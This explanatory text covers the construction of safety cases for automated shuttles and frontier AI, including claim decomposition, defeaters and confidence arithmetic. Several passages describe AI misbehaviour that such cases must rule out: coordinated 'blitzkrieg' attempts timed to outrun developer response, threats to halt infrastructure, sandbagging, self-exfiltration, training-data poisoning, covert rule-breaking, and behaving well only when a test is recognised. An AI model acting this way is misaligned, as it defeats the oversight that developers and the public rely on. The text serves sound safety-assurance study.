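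| Product and process | Whether evidence concerns the vehicle or the organisation | Thin evidence about the vehicle behind thick evidence about procedures | The team followed the process, and the process catches the faults that matter |

Splitting a claim by component suits a company that buys parts, because each supplier can take responsibility for a branch. Suppose the camera system recognises a person within 0.3 seconds and the brakes respond within 0.2 seconds, but the message between them takes another 0.1 seconds. Both suppliers have met their specifications, but the shuttle, travelling at 6 metres per second on a wet road, now needs 9.6 metres to stop instead of 9.

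The system boundary can also be too narrow. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against considering only the equipment or the algorithm and forgetting the service around it. Their example is the distribution of updates. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. A tree of the shuttle's parts may omit the server that sends the shuttle new software.

Splitting a claim by life-cycle stage lets readers see decisions that no final test would reveal, including why the designers relied on a visibility of nine metres. Problems tend to arise at the handovers between stages. For example, the designers may assume that the operator replaces tyres early, while the operator follows the tyre maker's looser schedule. The design and operation branches can each look complete despite this mismatch.

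A route to harm is a sequence of events. For example, a parked van hides a child, the shuttle's camera detects her late, the road is wet, and the shuttle hits her. Anyone reading the sequence can suggest ways to interrupt it, such as banning parking. AI researchers call such a sequence a threat model or risk model. Frontier safety cases often start from these, probably because general-purpose models have no long accident record to compile a hazard log from.

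Loba and colleagues used this split between product and process for automated lorries. It stops a company from passing off one kind of evidence as the other. For example, a record that the annotators were well trained is weak evidence that the network recognises wheelchair users.

Most real cases combine several of these splits, for example by dividing the claim first by hazard and then by stage. This helps because another split often covers a problem that the first one misses.

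### The building blocks of CAE

The five kinds of step that Assurance 2.0 allows are the standard building blocks of CAE. This chain for the shuttle uses each of them once:

```
The shuttle is acceptably safe on its route
    concretion
It has at most 0.5 injury crashes per million km
    decomposition
Collisions with people outside account for at most 0.3 of these,
hard braking for at most 0.1, and everything else for at most 0.1
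    calculation (for collisions)
It fails to stop for at most 1 in 10,000 people who step out
    substitution
It fails to stop for at most 1 in 10,000 dummies on the track
    evidence incorporation
Report on the track tests
```

Concretion replaces a vague claim with a precise one. Its side-claim here is that 0.5 injury crashes per million kilometres captures what "acceptably safe" means. The regulator accepts this, but the operator and the pedestrians' association don't, so the parties disagree about the first step.

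The side-claim for the decomposition is that every injury crash belongs to one of the three groups, which is true by definition because one group is "everything else". But the company then has to defend a limit on accidents it cannot describe.

Suppose people step into the shuttle's path 3,000 times per million kilometres, and every failure to stop injures someone. An allowance of 0.3 collisions per million kilometres then permits one failure to stop in 10,000 encounters. But the company earlier required its network to recognise people in only 99.9% of encounters, which would allow three misses per million kilometres, ten times too many. Either the network has to improve or a separate emergency brake has to prevent injury in nine out of ten of the cases the network misses. Both numbers looked reasonable on their own, and nobody would have noticed the mismatch without a step that connects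 them.

Substituting dummies for pedestrians requires the side-claim that the two are similar enough. Evidence incorporation requires the side-claim that the report establishes the lowest claim. If that claim is a failure rate of one in 10,000, establishing it takes a great many tests with dummies.

### A method for frontier AI

Clymer and colleagues published one of the first step-by-step methods for frontier AI in 2024. They modelled it on failure modes and effects analysis, a technique in which engineers go through a system's parts and ask how each could fail and with what result. It has six steps:

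1. Describe the whole system and the decision at issue. The system, or "macrosystem", includes the AI models, other software and people. The decision might be to give 1,000 beta users access through a chat window.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes. "The system won't cause a catastrophe" becomes a set of narrower claims, for example that the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stay on the company's servers.
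3. Justify the assumptions that don't depend on the AI's behaviour, such as that outsiders cannot steal the weights without help from the AI. Auditors can test this by attacking the company's security.
4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems. One subsystem might be a single copy of a model together with a second model that monitors its output.
5. Assess the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome on its own.
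6. Assess the risk that several subsystems cause one together.

The method therefore splits the claim by outcome in step 2 and by component in step 4. Step 6 checks for anything the split by component leaves out.

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for steps 5 and 6 into four families. An *inability* argument is that the AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A *control* argument is that it could not cause one given the measures around it. A *trustworthiness* argument is that it would behave as intended even though it could cause great harm. A *deference* argument is that credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe. The researchers expected developers to use these families in roughly this order as models became more powerful.

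Step 5 includes some arithmetic that shows why step 6 matters. Suppose 100 subsystems each attempt something catastrophic, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

```
1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 ≈ 63%
```

Clymer and colleagues think this formula is wrong for most cases because developers react to failed attempts. Suppose they catch 30% of attempts and shut everything down the first time they catch one. A catastrophe then happens only if a success comes before the first catch:

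```
P(success) / (P(caught) + P(success)) = 0.01 / 0.31 ≈ 3%
```

The real figure could be higher, since an AI that fails unnoticed may learn from the attempt. To allow for this, the researchers suggest letting the AI practise before measuring its success rate.

The 3% also depends on the attempts coming one after another. If all 100 subsystems act at once, the developers have no time to respond, and the risk goes back to 63%. Clymer and colleagues call this strategy a "blitzkrieg" and list it under step 6 with two others. In one, AI systems that run hospitals or power grids threaten to stop working, and in the other, many systems pool their intelligence to do what none could do alone. Even a good test of a single subsystem would not reveal any of these strategies.

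Step 6 is also the hardest to carry out. Testers can't easily train a thousand models to take over a mock company, so Clymer and colleagues propose indirect measures, such as watching for illicit messages or tracking how the quality of dangerous research changes as the number of cooperating systems grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000.

### Arguing that a model cannot do something

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), written partly at what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), contains the most detailed inability argument. Its template covers cyberattacks and uses Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) to work down from "no unacceptable cyber risk" to test results.

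It first divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. This split is complete by definition, like the shuttle's "everything else". For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the developer claims that the AI system cannot help a technical non-expert find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

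Nobody can test that on a real power station, so the developer substitutes proxy tasks, here "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. The side-claims are that these exercises predict real ability and that the pass mark separates non-experts from apprentices. Goemans and colleagues name a defeater for the first side-claim: evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model is bad at.

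The lowest level concerns the tests. A low score is evidence of inability only if the testers drew out everything the model can do. They might have made too little effort, for example by giving the model no tools, or the model might have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the template, the side-claim that these are the only two ways to underestimate a model is an unsupported assumption.

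Developers save work by first testing the risk models that demand the least skill. If an AI model can't manage these, it probably can't manage harder ones. This inference assumes that an AI model's abilities develop in about the same order as a person's. The argument also fails once the AI model passes the easiest test, and the developer then has to start again with harder risk models or find another kind of argument.

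In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. At that level a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. An inability argument has to rule this out, so OpenAI could no longer use one for Astra at that level.

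Outside tests support this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had a 39% success rate on hard challenges that involve attacking real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes AISI simulations in which a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also broke into an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had done this, and the template's example concerns the same kind of target.

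Inability arguments may still work for weaker models and for narrower claims. Neither of the OpenAI models that Irregular tested solved an "Elite" challenge. For general claims about cyber risk from the leading models, developers have had to move on to the next family of arguments. OpenAI defended the release of Astra by describing its safeguards. In the company's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would get through about 59% of the time, so the argument also depends on the company noticing suspicious accounts.

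*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes how to structure such a case. Testers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and the developer enters that estimate into a quantitative model of how much the AI would help attackers. The case still includes side-claims about good tests, but they now concern the skill of the people attacking the safeguards.

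### Nine routes to sabotage

Anthropic (2025) produced the first substantial decomposition for a model already in use. Its pilot report covers "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4, the risk that the model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes cases where people deliberately use the model to do harm.

Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explains that the team had intended to write a simpler case with three separate arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it was not inclined to attempt it, and that the company would notice and intervene if it tried. Any one of these would have been enough to support the case, even if the other two failed.

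None of the three was strong enough. Without monitoring, current models can already do a lot of harm. Bowman is fairly convinced that they have no hidden malign intentions, but he could not rule out that an odd context might occasionally make a model behave abnormally. And no frontier developer had all the infrastructure needed to catch every attempt.

The team instead listed nine "pathways" to catastrophe and argued against each one separately, using a few dozen smaller claims. For every pathway, the report estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest actions would be. It then rates the factors that reduce the risk. Two of those factors appear in all nine:

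| Pathway | Frequency and difficulty | Model's lack of harmful goals | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways | High, low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Low, high | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for future models to use | Low, high | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate, moderate | Strong | Moderate |
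| Leaking the company's information | Low, low | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself out and operating independently | Low, high | Moderate | Strong |
| Running unauthorised copies inside the company | Moderate, high | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | High, moderate | Strong | Moderate |

In the first row, for example, monitoring offers little protection against deliberately poor work, because a model can miss an easy opportunity without any visible reasoning about it. But a model would have to do this very often to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic had found no sign of goals stable enough to make a model do so. People still took part in every critical piece of research. The company estimated that selective poor work would at most triple the time needed for a given experiment.

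The leak pathway was the hardest to rule out, since a single simple action would be enough. In a small test, Opus 4 leaked nothing in any of 11 scenarios, each run ten times, though Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot exclude rare cases. The report counts leaks as a route to catastrophe because they would weaken Anthropic, and it assumes that Anthropic's effectiveness reduces the overall risk from AI. Someone who thinks the company is speeding up a dangerous race would reject that assumption and might remove the pathway or count some leaks as a benefit.

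The side-claim for the whole report is that the nine pathways are "sufficiently representative", so that a strong case against each gives reasonably high assurance against the rest. This is weaker than claiming the list is complete, because it allows for unlisted pathways as long as the same protections would stop them. The main support seems to be the judgement of the people who drew up the list. Bowman recalls that they kept refining it until they felt reasonably confident.

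He also learned that most of the six months went into finding out who inside the company would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. The team had to talk to hundreds of people. These questions had not come up in years of exercises with imaginary models. The team also found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although two or three of the pathways depended on it. They could see how much depended on it because they had split the claim by route, whereas a split by component might have recorded the problem once, as a minor fault.

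Anthropic kept the format for its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had agreed with the pilot's conclusion. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, but judged several sub-claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic now splits sabotage risk into eight pathways, and another of its risk reports covers automated AI research as a separate threat model alongside sabotage. The latest report, discussed in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and covers events up to 15 July. It is organised by type of risk and then by threat model.

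The top-level claim has stayed vague. The pilot uses the wording "very low, but not completely negligible" because its team could not agree on a probability. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of a system card, changing "low" alignment risk to "very low" to match the body of the document (Anthropic, 2026). Without a precise definition of either phrase, an outsider can't tell how large that correction was.

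### The York group's whole-system argument

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, safety engineers at the University of York (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) propose a "balanced, integrated and grounded" structure. At the top is an ethics argument about whether the benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. One of its sub-claims is that no group bears risk without getting any benefit. Next are arguments about the safety of each system in its setting. Arguments about the AI models inside those systems, whether built for one purpose or for general use, come last.

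If the shuttle company used a general-purpose model to interpret a police officer's hand signals, the developer's safety case for that model would support only one low-level claim in the company's own safety case. The company would still have to argue about the vehicle, the street and the people on it. Habli and colleagues object that frontier safety cases treat the claim about the model almost in isolation. They point out that a model's ability to explain how to make a weapon leads to harm only if someone has the intention and the materials to make one.

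Their example from intensive care shows what the system level adds. Under the written procedure, nurses must wait for a prescription before giving a drug by infusion. In emergencies, they sometimes give the drug on a doctor's spoken instruction and get the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment. An engineer who divided the claim by component, or who read only the procedure, would miss this hazard.

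The structure also has a place for side-claims. In GSN, a small black square on a link between two boxes points to a separate argument for trusting that link. Habli and colleagues put a square where the system argument refers to its list of hazardous scenarios, and the attached argument has to cover how the team generated, reviewed and updated the list.

The wording of a sub-claim can still leave a lot out. For example, one requirement for a wildfire-detection satellite service is that it identify 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument has captured. A fire that the instrument never captured doesn't count against the 95%, though people living near it would presumably want it counted.

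The BIG argument is a framework, and its users have to supply most of the content. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. Putting fairness at the top means a company has to address it, but the company still has to define a fair distribution.

### The critique from York and the replies

In 2026, Feakins and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the BIG argument, criticized the frontier approach because developers build safety cases only for deployment. They also objected that researchers who consider earlier stages tend to propose separate cases for them, such as a "pretraining safety case", which splits up a process whose parts depend on each other. For example, a decision about training data can determine which safeguards a model needs a year later.

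They found that the cyber template lacks an argument linking the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks to its evidence. That evidence is that the developer monitors for such attacks, will revise the safety case if it finds any, and has an emergency plan. At most, this supports a different claim, that the developer would notice a novel attack and withdraw the model before serious damage occurred. Stating this missing claim makes it easy to challenge. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that the damage might come too quickly, a company might hesitate to withdraw a profitable product, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

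Another objection is that the hazards are too narrow. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model pursuing a badly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions of dollars. Bloomfield and Rushby have a similar worry. They expect serious harm, even without a malicious user, from AI that is merely good enough to replace people or not quite good enough for the work it takes over.

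Feakins and colleagues' alternative is open to the same objection. Their sample tree begins with the claim that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It covers two hazardous events, deceptive behaviour by the model and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and divides each into development, deployment and post-deployment. They present the tree only as an illustration. But in their discussion of weapons risk, the developer trains the model on human feedback and may then accept that it flatters users more. The tree has no branch for this new harm because its top-level claim covers only catastrophes.

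Frontier AI researchers had already conceded much of this. AISI called the cyber template a proof of concept and wrote that a full case would include arguments about the organisation, such as its safety culture and staff training. Goemans and colleagues did not think a complete safety case for a frontier model was feasible yet. Buhl and colleagues did not claim their sketch was sufficient or sound. Clymer and colleagues noted that their method could be adapted to decisions about training. Bowman prefers the term "risk report" because in other fields "safety case" implies methods based on decades of accident statistics.

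These are good answers to the charge of overclaiming. They also give a reason to start small, because a partial argument that people can examine is more useful than a complete one that nobody can write. The objection about timing is harder to answer. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and its sabotage report in the autumn, so the report could not have affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation during training would come closer to what the York group wants.

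### Templates and a tender with no right answer

A company that starts from a template is less likely to forget a whole branch of the argument. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that existing templates each covered only part of the problem and used terms inconsistently, so two teams could mean different things by a "robustness claim". They classify the types of claim, argument and evidence that appear in AI safety cases and use these types to build templates for whole cases. They also offer four "patterns", reusable pieces of argument that deal with abilities that developers discover only through testing, comparison with a baseline when no correct answer exists, systems that keep changing, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold.

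Lee and colleagues' case study is an AI system that a government uses to evaluate tenders. It makes a good test because there is no established correct answer about which bid should have won. The usual solution is to make a comparative claim, for instance that the system's decisions are no worse than those of the officials who did the work before. Lee and colleagues call this reasoning about marginal risk, and they note that the existing system used as the baseline was often never formally certified.

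Suppose the AI and a panel of officials agree on 90 of 100 past tenders. This doesn't show which was right about the other ten. Both may also be wrong about some of the 90, for example if the officials favoured familiar suppliers and the AI learned to do the same. The comparative claim therefore needs the side-claim that the officials' decisions were acceptable, which a losing bidder has reason to dispute. One way to support it would be to have reviewers who weren't involved in the original decisions judge a sample of the old bids with the suppliers' names removed.

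The pattern for changing systems also applies when a government department depends on a model that an outside company updates without notice. The department's safety case then needs a side-claim that the version it tested is the version it now uses to read bids.

### Looking for what the split left out

Goemans and colleagues think uncertainty about completeness may be the core challenge for frontier safety cases. No method removes this uncertainty, but several checks can reveal gaps.

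Sub-claims can each be true while the overall claim is false. If the shuttle company had allowed each of its three groups of crashes a rate of 0.2 per million kilometres, each might have looked acceptable against the regulator's limit of 0.5, but the total would have been 0.6. The groups can also interact physically. Harder braking lowers the first group's rate and raises the second's, so engineers should measure both with the same brake settings. Otherwise the company could accidentally combine collision results from a hard-braking shuttle with comfort results from a gently braking one.

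Sub-claims can overlap. If the shuttle brakes hard, throws a passenger to the floor and still hits a pedestrian, the accident could appear in two branches. Counting it twice makes the shuttle look more dangerous than it is, which is a fairly harmless error. Overlap is much worse when two branches rely on the same supporting claim. In Anthropic's pilot report, all nine pathways rely partly on the claim that the model lacks stable harmful goals. If that claim is false, all nine arguments become weaker. The report also relies on the model's limited abilities to justify simple monitoring as sufficient, so those two protections could fail together. OpenAI's failure to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face was of this kind. A reviewer can look for such dependence by deleting one low-level claim at a time and marking every branch that needs it. The next section covers how to combine the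 resulting doubts.

One way to find hazards nobody listed is to assume that every sub-claim is true and the top-level claim is false, then explain how that could have happened. For the shuttle's first tree, this quickly leads to the battery fire. Another way is to split the same claim differently and check that the old tree covers every item in the new one. A list of life-cycle stages would include overnight charging, which a list of hazards met in traffic would probably omit.

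A company can estimate how many hazards it has missed with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose its engineers list 40 hazards and an outside team, working separately, lists 30, of which 24 are also on the engineers' list. The outside team found 24 of the engineers' 40 hazards, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four hazards are on neither list.

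The estimate is probably too low, because people with similar training overlook similar things. The outside team should therefore include people who see the street differently, such as a bus driver, a wheelchair user and a parent from the school. They may list things that the engineers do not regard as hazards, such as the shuttle's cameras filming children at the school gate. The estimate works only if both teams look for the same kind of thing, so the company and the parents would first have to agree on which harms belong in the safety case.

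## Attaching evidence and saying how confident the case is

Every branch of the shuttle's tree ends in a claim that rests on evidence. There, a reviewer asks what someone measured and whether that matches the sub-claim. These two questions correspond to the measured and useful claims of Assurance 2.0.

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues list ways a software test can mislead. The testers may run a different version of the program, depart from the procedure or corrupt the results before anyone analyses them. They may also rely on a faulty "oracle", the rule or answer key used to judge whether a result is correct.

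In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use a small probability model of software testing to show how much the oracle, the means of judging whether a test passed, matters. In the model, a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time, but an incorrect one also passes 33% of the time, partly because the oracle is poor. Requiring a specification that is easy to test lowers the incorrect program's pass rate to 13%. The input figures are invented, but the model's structure is realistic. Testers derive the oracle from the specification, so a mistaken specification usually produces a mistaken oracle, and the wrong program passes.

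The choice of oracle can also settle a dispute without anyone noticing. If the track software scores every run without a collision as a pass, those runs pass even when the shuttle throws its passengers to the floor.

### Benchmarks, red teams, field data and process records

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model solved under particular conditions, but the sub-claim is usually about what the model could do for a real user with more time, better tools and a different problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) also raises the concern that an aggregate score can miss a real capability. A model that solves 20% of hacking tasks overall may solve nearly all the tasks of one type, and an attacker may need only that type.

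Red-team results can prove that a system has a weakness, but they are weaker evidence that it has none, because an unsuccessful campaign mostly shows what one team could not do in the time it had.

Field data are the most direct evidence for the sub-claim because they record real use, but they include only what somebody noticed and reported. Attackers try to stay hidden, so a year without a known AI-assisted attack is weaker evidence of safety than a year without a known shuttle crash. Minor injuries aboard the shuttle may also go unreported.

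Process records show that people did something, such as reviewing the hazard log, but the sub-claim usually depends on how well they did it. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe the same gap in safety standards for machinery. The standards set target failure probabilities for random hardware faults, but for software they list measures to apply without specifying how effective those measures must be.

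*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examines a technique that scores the trustworthiness of a hazard log with four questions, including whether a second person checked the log and whether there is information on the staff's competence. In an extreme case, a log from two engineers with a long history of incompetence could earn the top score, because a record of their incompetence counts as information on their competence.

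### Models that recognise a test

A track test works partly because brakes behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, but language models may behave differently when tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92.

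Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

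The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, said that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. That month Anthropic reported that Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had said so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

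A measure that Bloomfield and Rushby take from the statistician I. J. Good shows what is lost. For a claim C and evidence E it is

```
log [ P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false) ]
```

Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. Suppose a harmless model passes a behaviour test 99% of the time and a harmful one passes 10% of the time. If a reviewer is 50% confident that a model is harmless, a pass should raise that confidence to about 91%. Now suppose the harmful model detects the test 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It then passes 82% of the time, and a pass should raise the reviewer's confidence only to about 55%. If it always detected the test, a pass would provide almost no evidence that the model is harmless, however many times the developer repeated the test.

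### Arguments attached to a single step

The doubt about test recognition concerns one link in the tree, between a test report and a claim about behaviour. Hawkins and colleagues deal with such doubts in separate "confidence arguments", each tied to a link by an "assurance claim point", the small black square of the BIG argument. There are three kinds of link that can carry one:

| Link | What the case asserts | What a confidence argument for the shuttle has to show |
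|---|---|---|
| From sub-claims to a claim | The sub-claims are enough | Limits on collisions, hard braking and everything else together establish the overall limit |
| From a claim or strategy to its context | The context is appropriate and trustworthy | The hazard log describes this shuttle on this route, and competent people compiled it |
| From evidence to a claim | The evidence is of the right kind and sound | Dummies are a fair test, and the testers followed the procedure |

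A confidence argument has to persuade a sceptical reader that there are grounds for the assertion, that its authors have identified the gaps in their knowledge, and that the remaining gaps are too small to cause concern. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an "assurance deficit". Counter-evidence might turn up in these gaps, so engineers can also use a list of them to decide where to look for it.

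The main reason for separating the arguments is to make them easier to read. When engineers put everything that might bear on safety into a single argument, it tends to become long and unfocused, and reviewers lose track of how the company controls each hazard. Under the proposed rule, engineers put only claims about the system and its parts in the main argument, and put test plans, tool records and staff training in the confidence arguments.

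Hawkins and colleagues originally wanted a confidence argument at every claim point, which would be a lot of work for a tree with hundreds of links. Hawkins now recommends them only for elements where the people writing the case need to demonstrate confidence. That is more practical, but it lets those people decide which links need scrutiny. As a check, Loba and colleagues sensibly suggest having them explain how they chose the links and why the resulting arguments provide enough confidence overall. The notation is now well established, since the Safety-Critical Systems Club added claim points to GSN in version 3 of its *GSN Community Standard* (2021).

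### Raising a doubt and answering it

The people who write confidence arguments usually want the case to succeed. Barrett and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning other people, including outsiders, to find flaws. They cite a missile defence system whose external reviewers found a risk of inadvertent launch, partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

In eliminative argumentation, people list the reasons a claim might be false or poorly supported and try to eliminate them one by one, rather than collecting support for the claim. These reasons are the defeaters introduced earlier, and there are three kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video of the shuttle hitting someone. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as the testers having used an old version of the software. An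 *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound.

All the dummies on the track ride on the same low metal platform, so one undercutting defeater for the shuttle is that the network may have learned to recognise the platform instead of the person. If so, thousands of successful stops show very little about whether the shuttle will stop for real pedestrians, who have no platform under them.

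To investigate this, the company sends the empty platform across the track 500 times, and the network never reports a person. It then edits the platform out of 5,000 recorded encounters and runs the network on them again. The network misses six dummies, compared with five in the original recordings. The company can use these invented results to answer the defeater, because a network that relied on the platform would have done much worse without it. It can't use them to answer a different defeater, such as that every dummy wore dark clothes.

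It is unclear how much confidence the company gains by answering a defeater. One view is that this only restores the confidence people had before someone raised it. Another is that a claim which has survived a serious challenge deserves more confidence than one that nobody has challenged. Barrett and colleagues leave the question open. The second view seems right when the challenge could easily have succeeded, but a team could inflate its confidence by listing silly doubts and answering them.

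Under Assurance 2.0, a claim challenged by a defeater counts as unsupported, as does every claim above it, until the authors refute the defeater or accept it as a small residual risk.

When people dispute the requirement, this rule can leave the top-level claim unsupported however good the engineering is. For example, the pedestrians' association can attach a defeater to the first step of the shuttle's case, saying that 0.5 injury crashes per million kilometres is not what "acceptably safe" means. No experiment with platforms or paint will resolve that defeater, and it would be wrong to call it a small residual doubt, because it is the association's main objection.

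### Adding up small doubts

A little doubt can remain about each part of the argument even after reviewers have dealt with every serious defeater. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If she predicts sun tomorrow, her record of being right 19 times out of 20 tells us how far to trust that forecast. Similarly, "at most 0.5 injury crashes" is a claim about the shuttle, while "95% confident" describes the case for that claim.

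If an argument needs ten sub-claims and reviewers give each a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the ten doubts:

```
In any case:      confidence in all ten ≥ 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 50%
If independent:   confidence in all ten = 0.95^10 ≈ 60%
```

If reviewers are 95% confident in each of ten sub-claims, their confidence that all ten are true should be at least 50%. This minimum holds however the doubts are related, although Barrett and colleagues write that it requires independence. Joint confidence is that low only if no two sub-claims can be false together. It could be as high as 95% if a single hidden mistake would make all ten false at once. To guarantee 95% joint confidence, reviewers would need to be at least 99.5% confident in each sub-claim.

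These figures are about whether all ten sub-claims are true. The shuttle might still be safe if one of them were false, since an argument with a false premise can have a true conclusion.

The arithmetic changes when two pieces of evidence support the same claim. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, both are wrong only 0.5% of the time (5% of 10%), so confidence rises to 99.5%. But the side-claim that the methods are independent also needs support. With 90% confidence in that, the overall figure falls to about 89.5%, lower than with testing alone. It seems wrong for extra evidence to reduce confidence, and their rule for evidence that overlaps completely would keep it at 95% by taking the higher of the two figures.

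Doubt about the argument also affects the risk itself. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two as follows:

```
overall risk = confidence × (risk if the argument is right)
             + (1 − confidence) × (risk if it is wrong)
```

Suppose the company argues that its shuttle has 0.4 injury crashes per million kilometres, and reviewers are 95% confident in the argument but think the rate could be 3 if it is wrong. The overall rate is then 0.53, just above the regulator's limit.

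When a safety case claims a very small risk, the chance that its argument is wrong can add more to the overall risk than the claimed figure does. Suppose a frontier AI case puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in ten million. If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the yearly chance of catastrophe would be one in 1,000 if it were, the overall risk is about one in 100,000 per year. That is a hundred times the claimed figure, so refining that figure would hardly change the overall risk.

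### Figures for a frontier AI case

Barrett and colleagues tried the arithmetic on part of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber template. They expanded its argument about novel attacks into a claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. For this to happen, monitoring has to detect the attack within one day, staff have to revise the safety case within five more, and the company has to switch the system off within another day. Counting the side-claims, seven parts of the argument needed a probability.

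They chose illustrative figures, such as 60% for the monitoring evidence and 80% for the evidence about switching off. Multiplying all the figures gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100% gave a minimum confidence below zero, which they rounded up to zero. For the claim to reach 95%, each of its seven parts would need about 99.3%. That much confidence is hard to imagine in a forecast of whether executives would switch off a profitable product, and a full case would have many more parts.

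Someone also has to supply the input figures. The researchers tested a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates, sees a summary of everyone's answers and then revises its own. Their panel was 50 instances of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, each told to play a role such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the predicted events happened.

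The panel then judged eight defeaters from the cyber template. It rated seven of them between 62% and 73% likely to hold, and the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, 19% likely. Ten repetitions of the whole procedure gave very similar results. This reproducibility is useful to an outside reviewer, but it doesn't show that the figures are accurate. Fifty instances of one model share the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. The seven similar ratings also look more like a default answer than a measurement, because the doubts they cover are quite different.

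Barrett and colleagues conclude that numerical confidence is difficult to establish but that trying to establish it can improve a case. Practitioners seem less hopeful. In interviews the paper cites, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

### Calculations that hide a problem

Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. They altered the inventors' own examples to see whether the techniques would give implausible results, and found such results for nine of the twelve. Two of the others had no worked example they could replicate, and the third had an example that did not suit this kind of test.

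Some techniques for calculating confidence let good evidence outweigh bad evidence that should make the argument fail. In one counterexample, an argument covers 21 hazards, and the evidence for one of them strongly suggests that the hazard remains. That evidence lowers the calculated support for safety only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the argument still passes.

The same example shows that the result can depend on how engineers count hazards. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, support for safety dropped from 0.77 to 0.08, even though neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

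With another technique, doubt about whether the list of hazards is complete barely lowers confidence in the system's safety. When confidence that the list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Someone who completely distrusted the hazard analysis would hardly be 86% sure that the system was safe.

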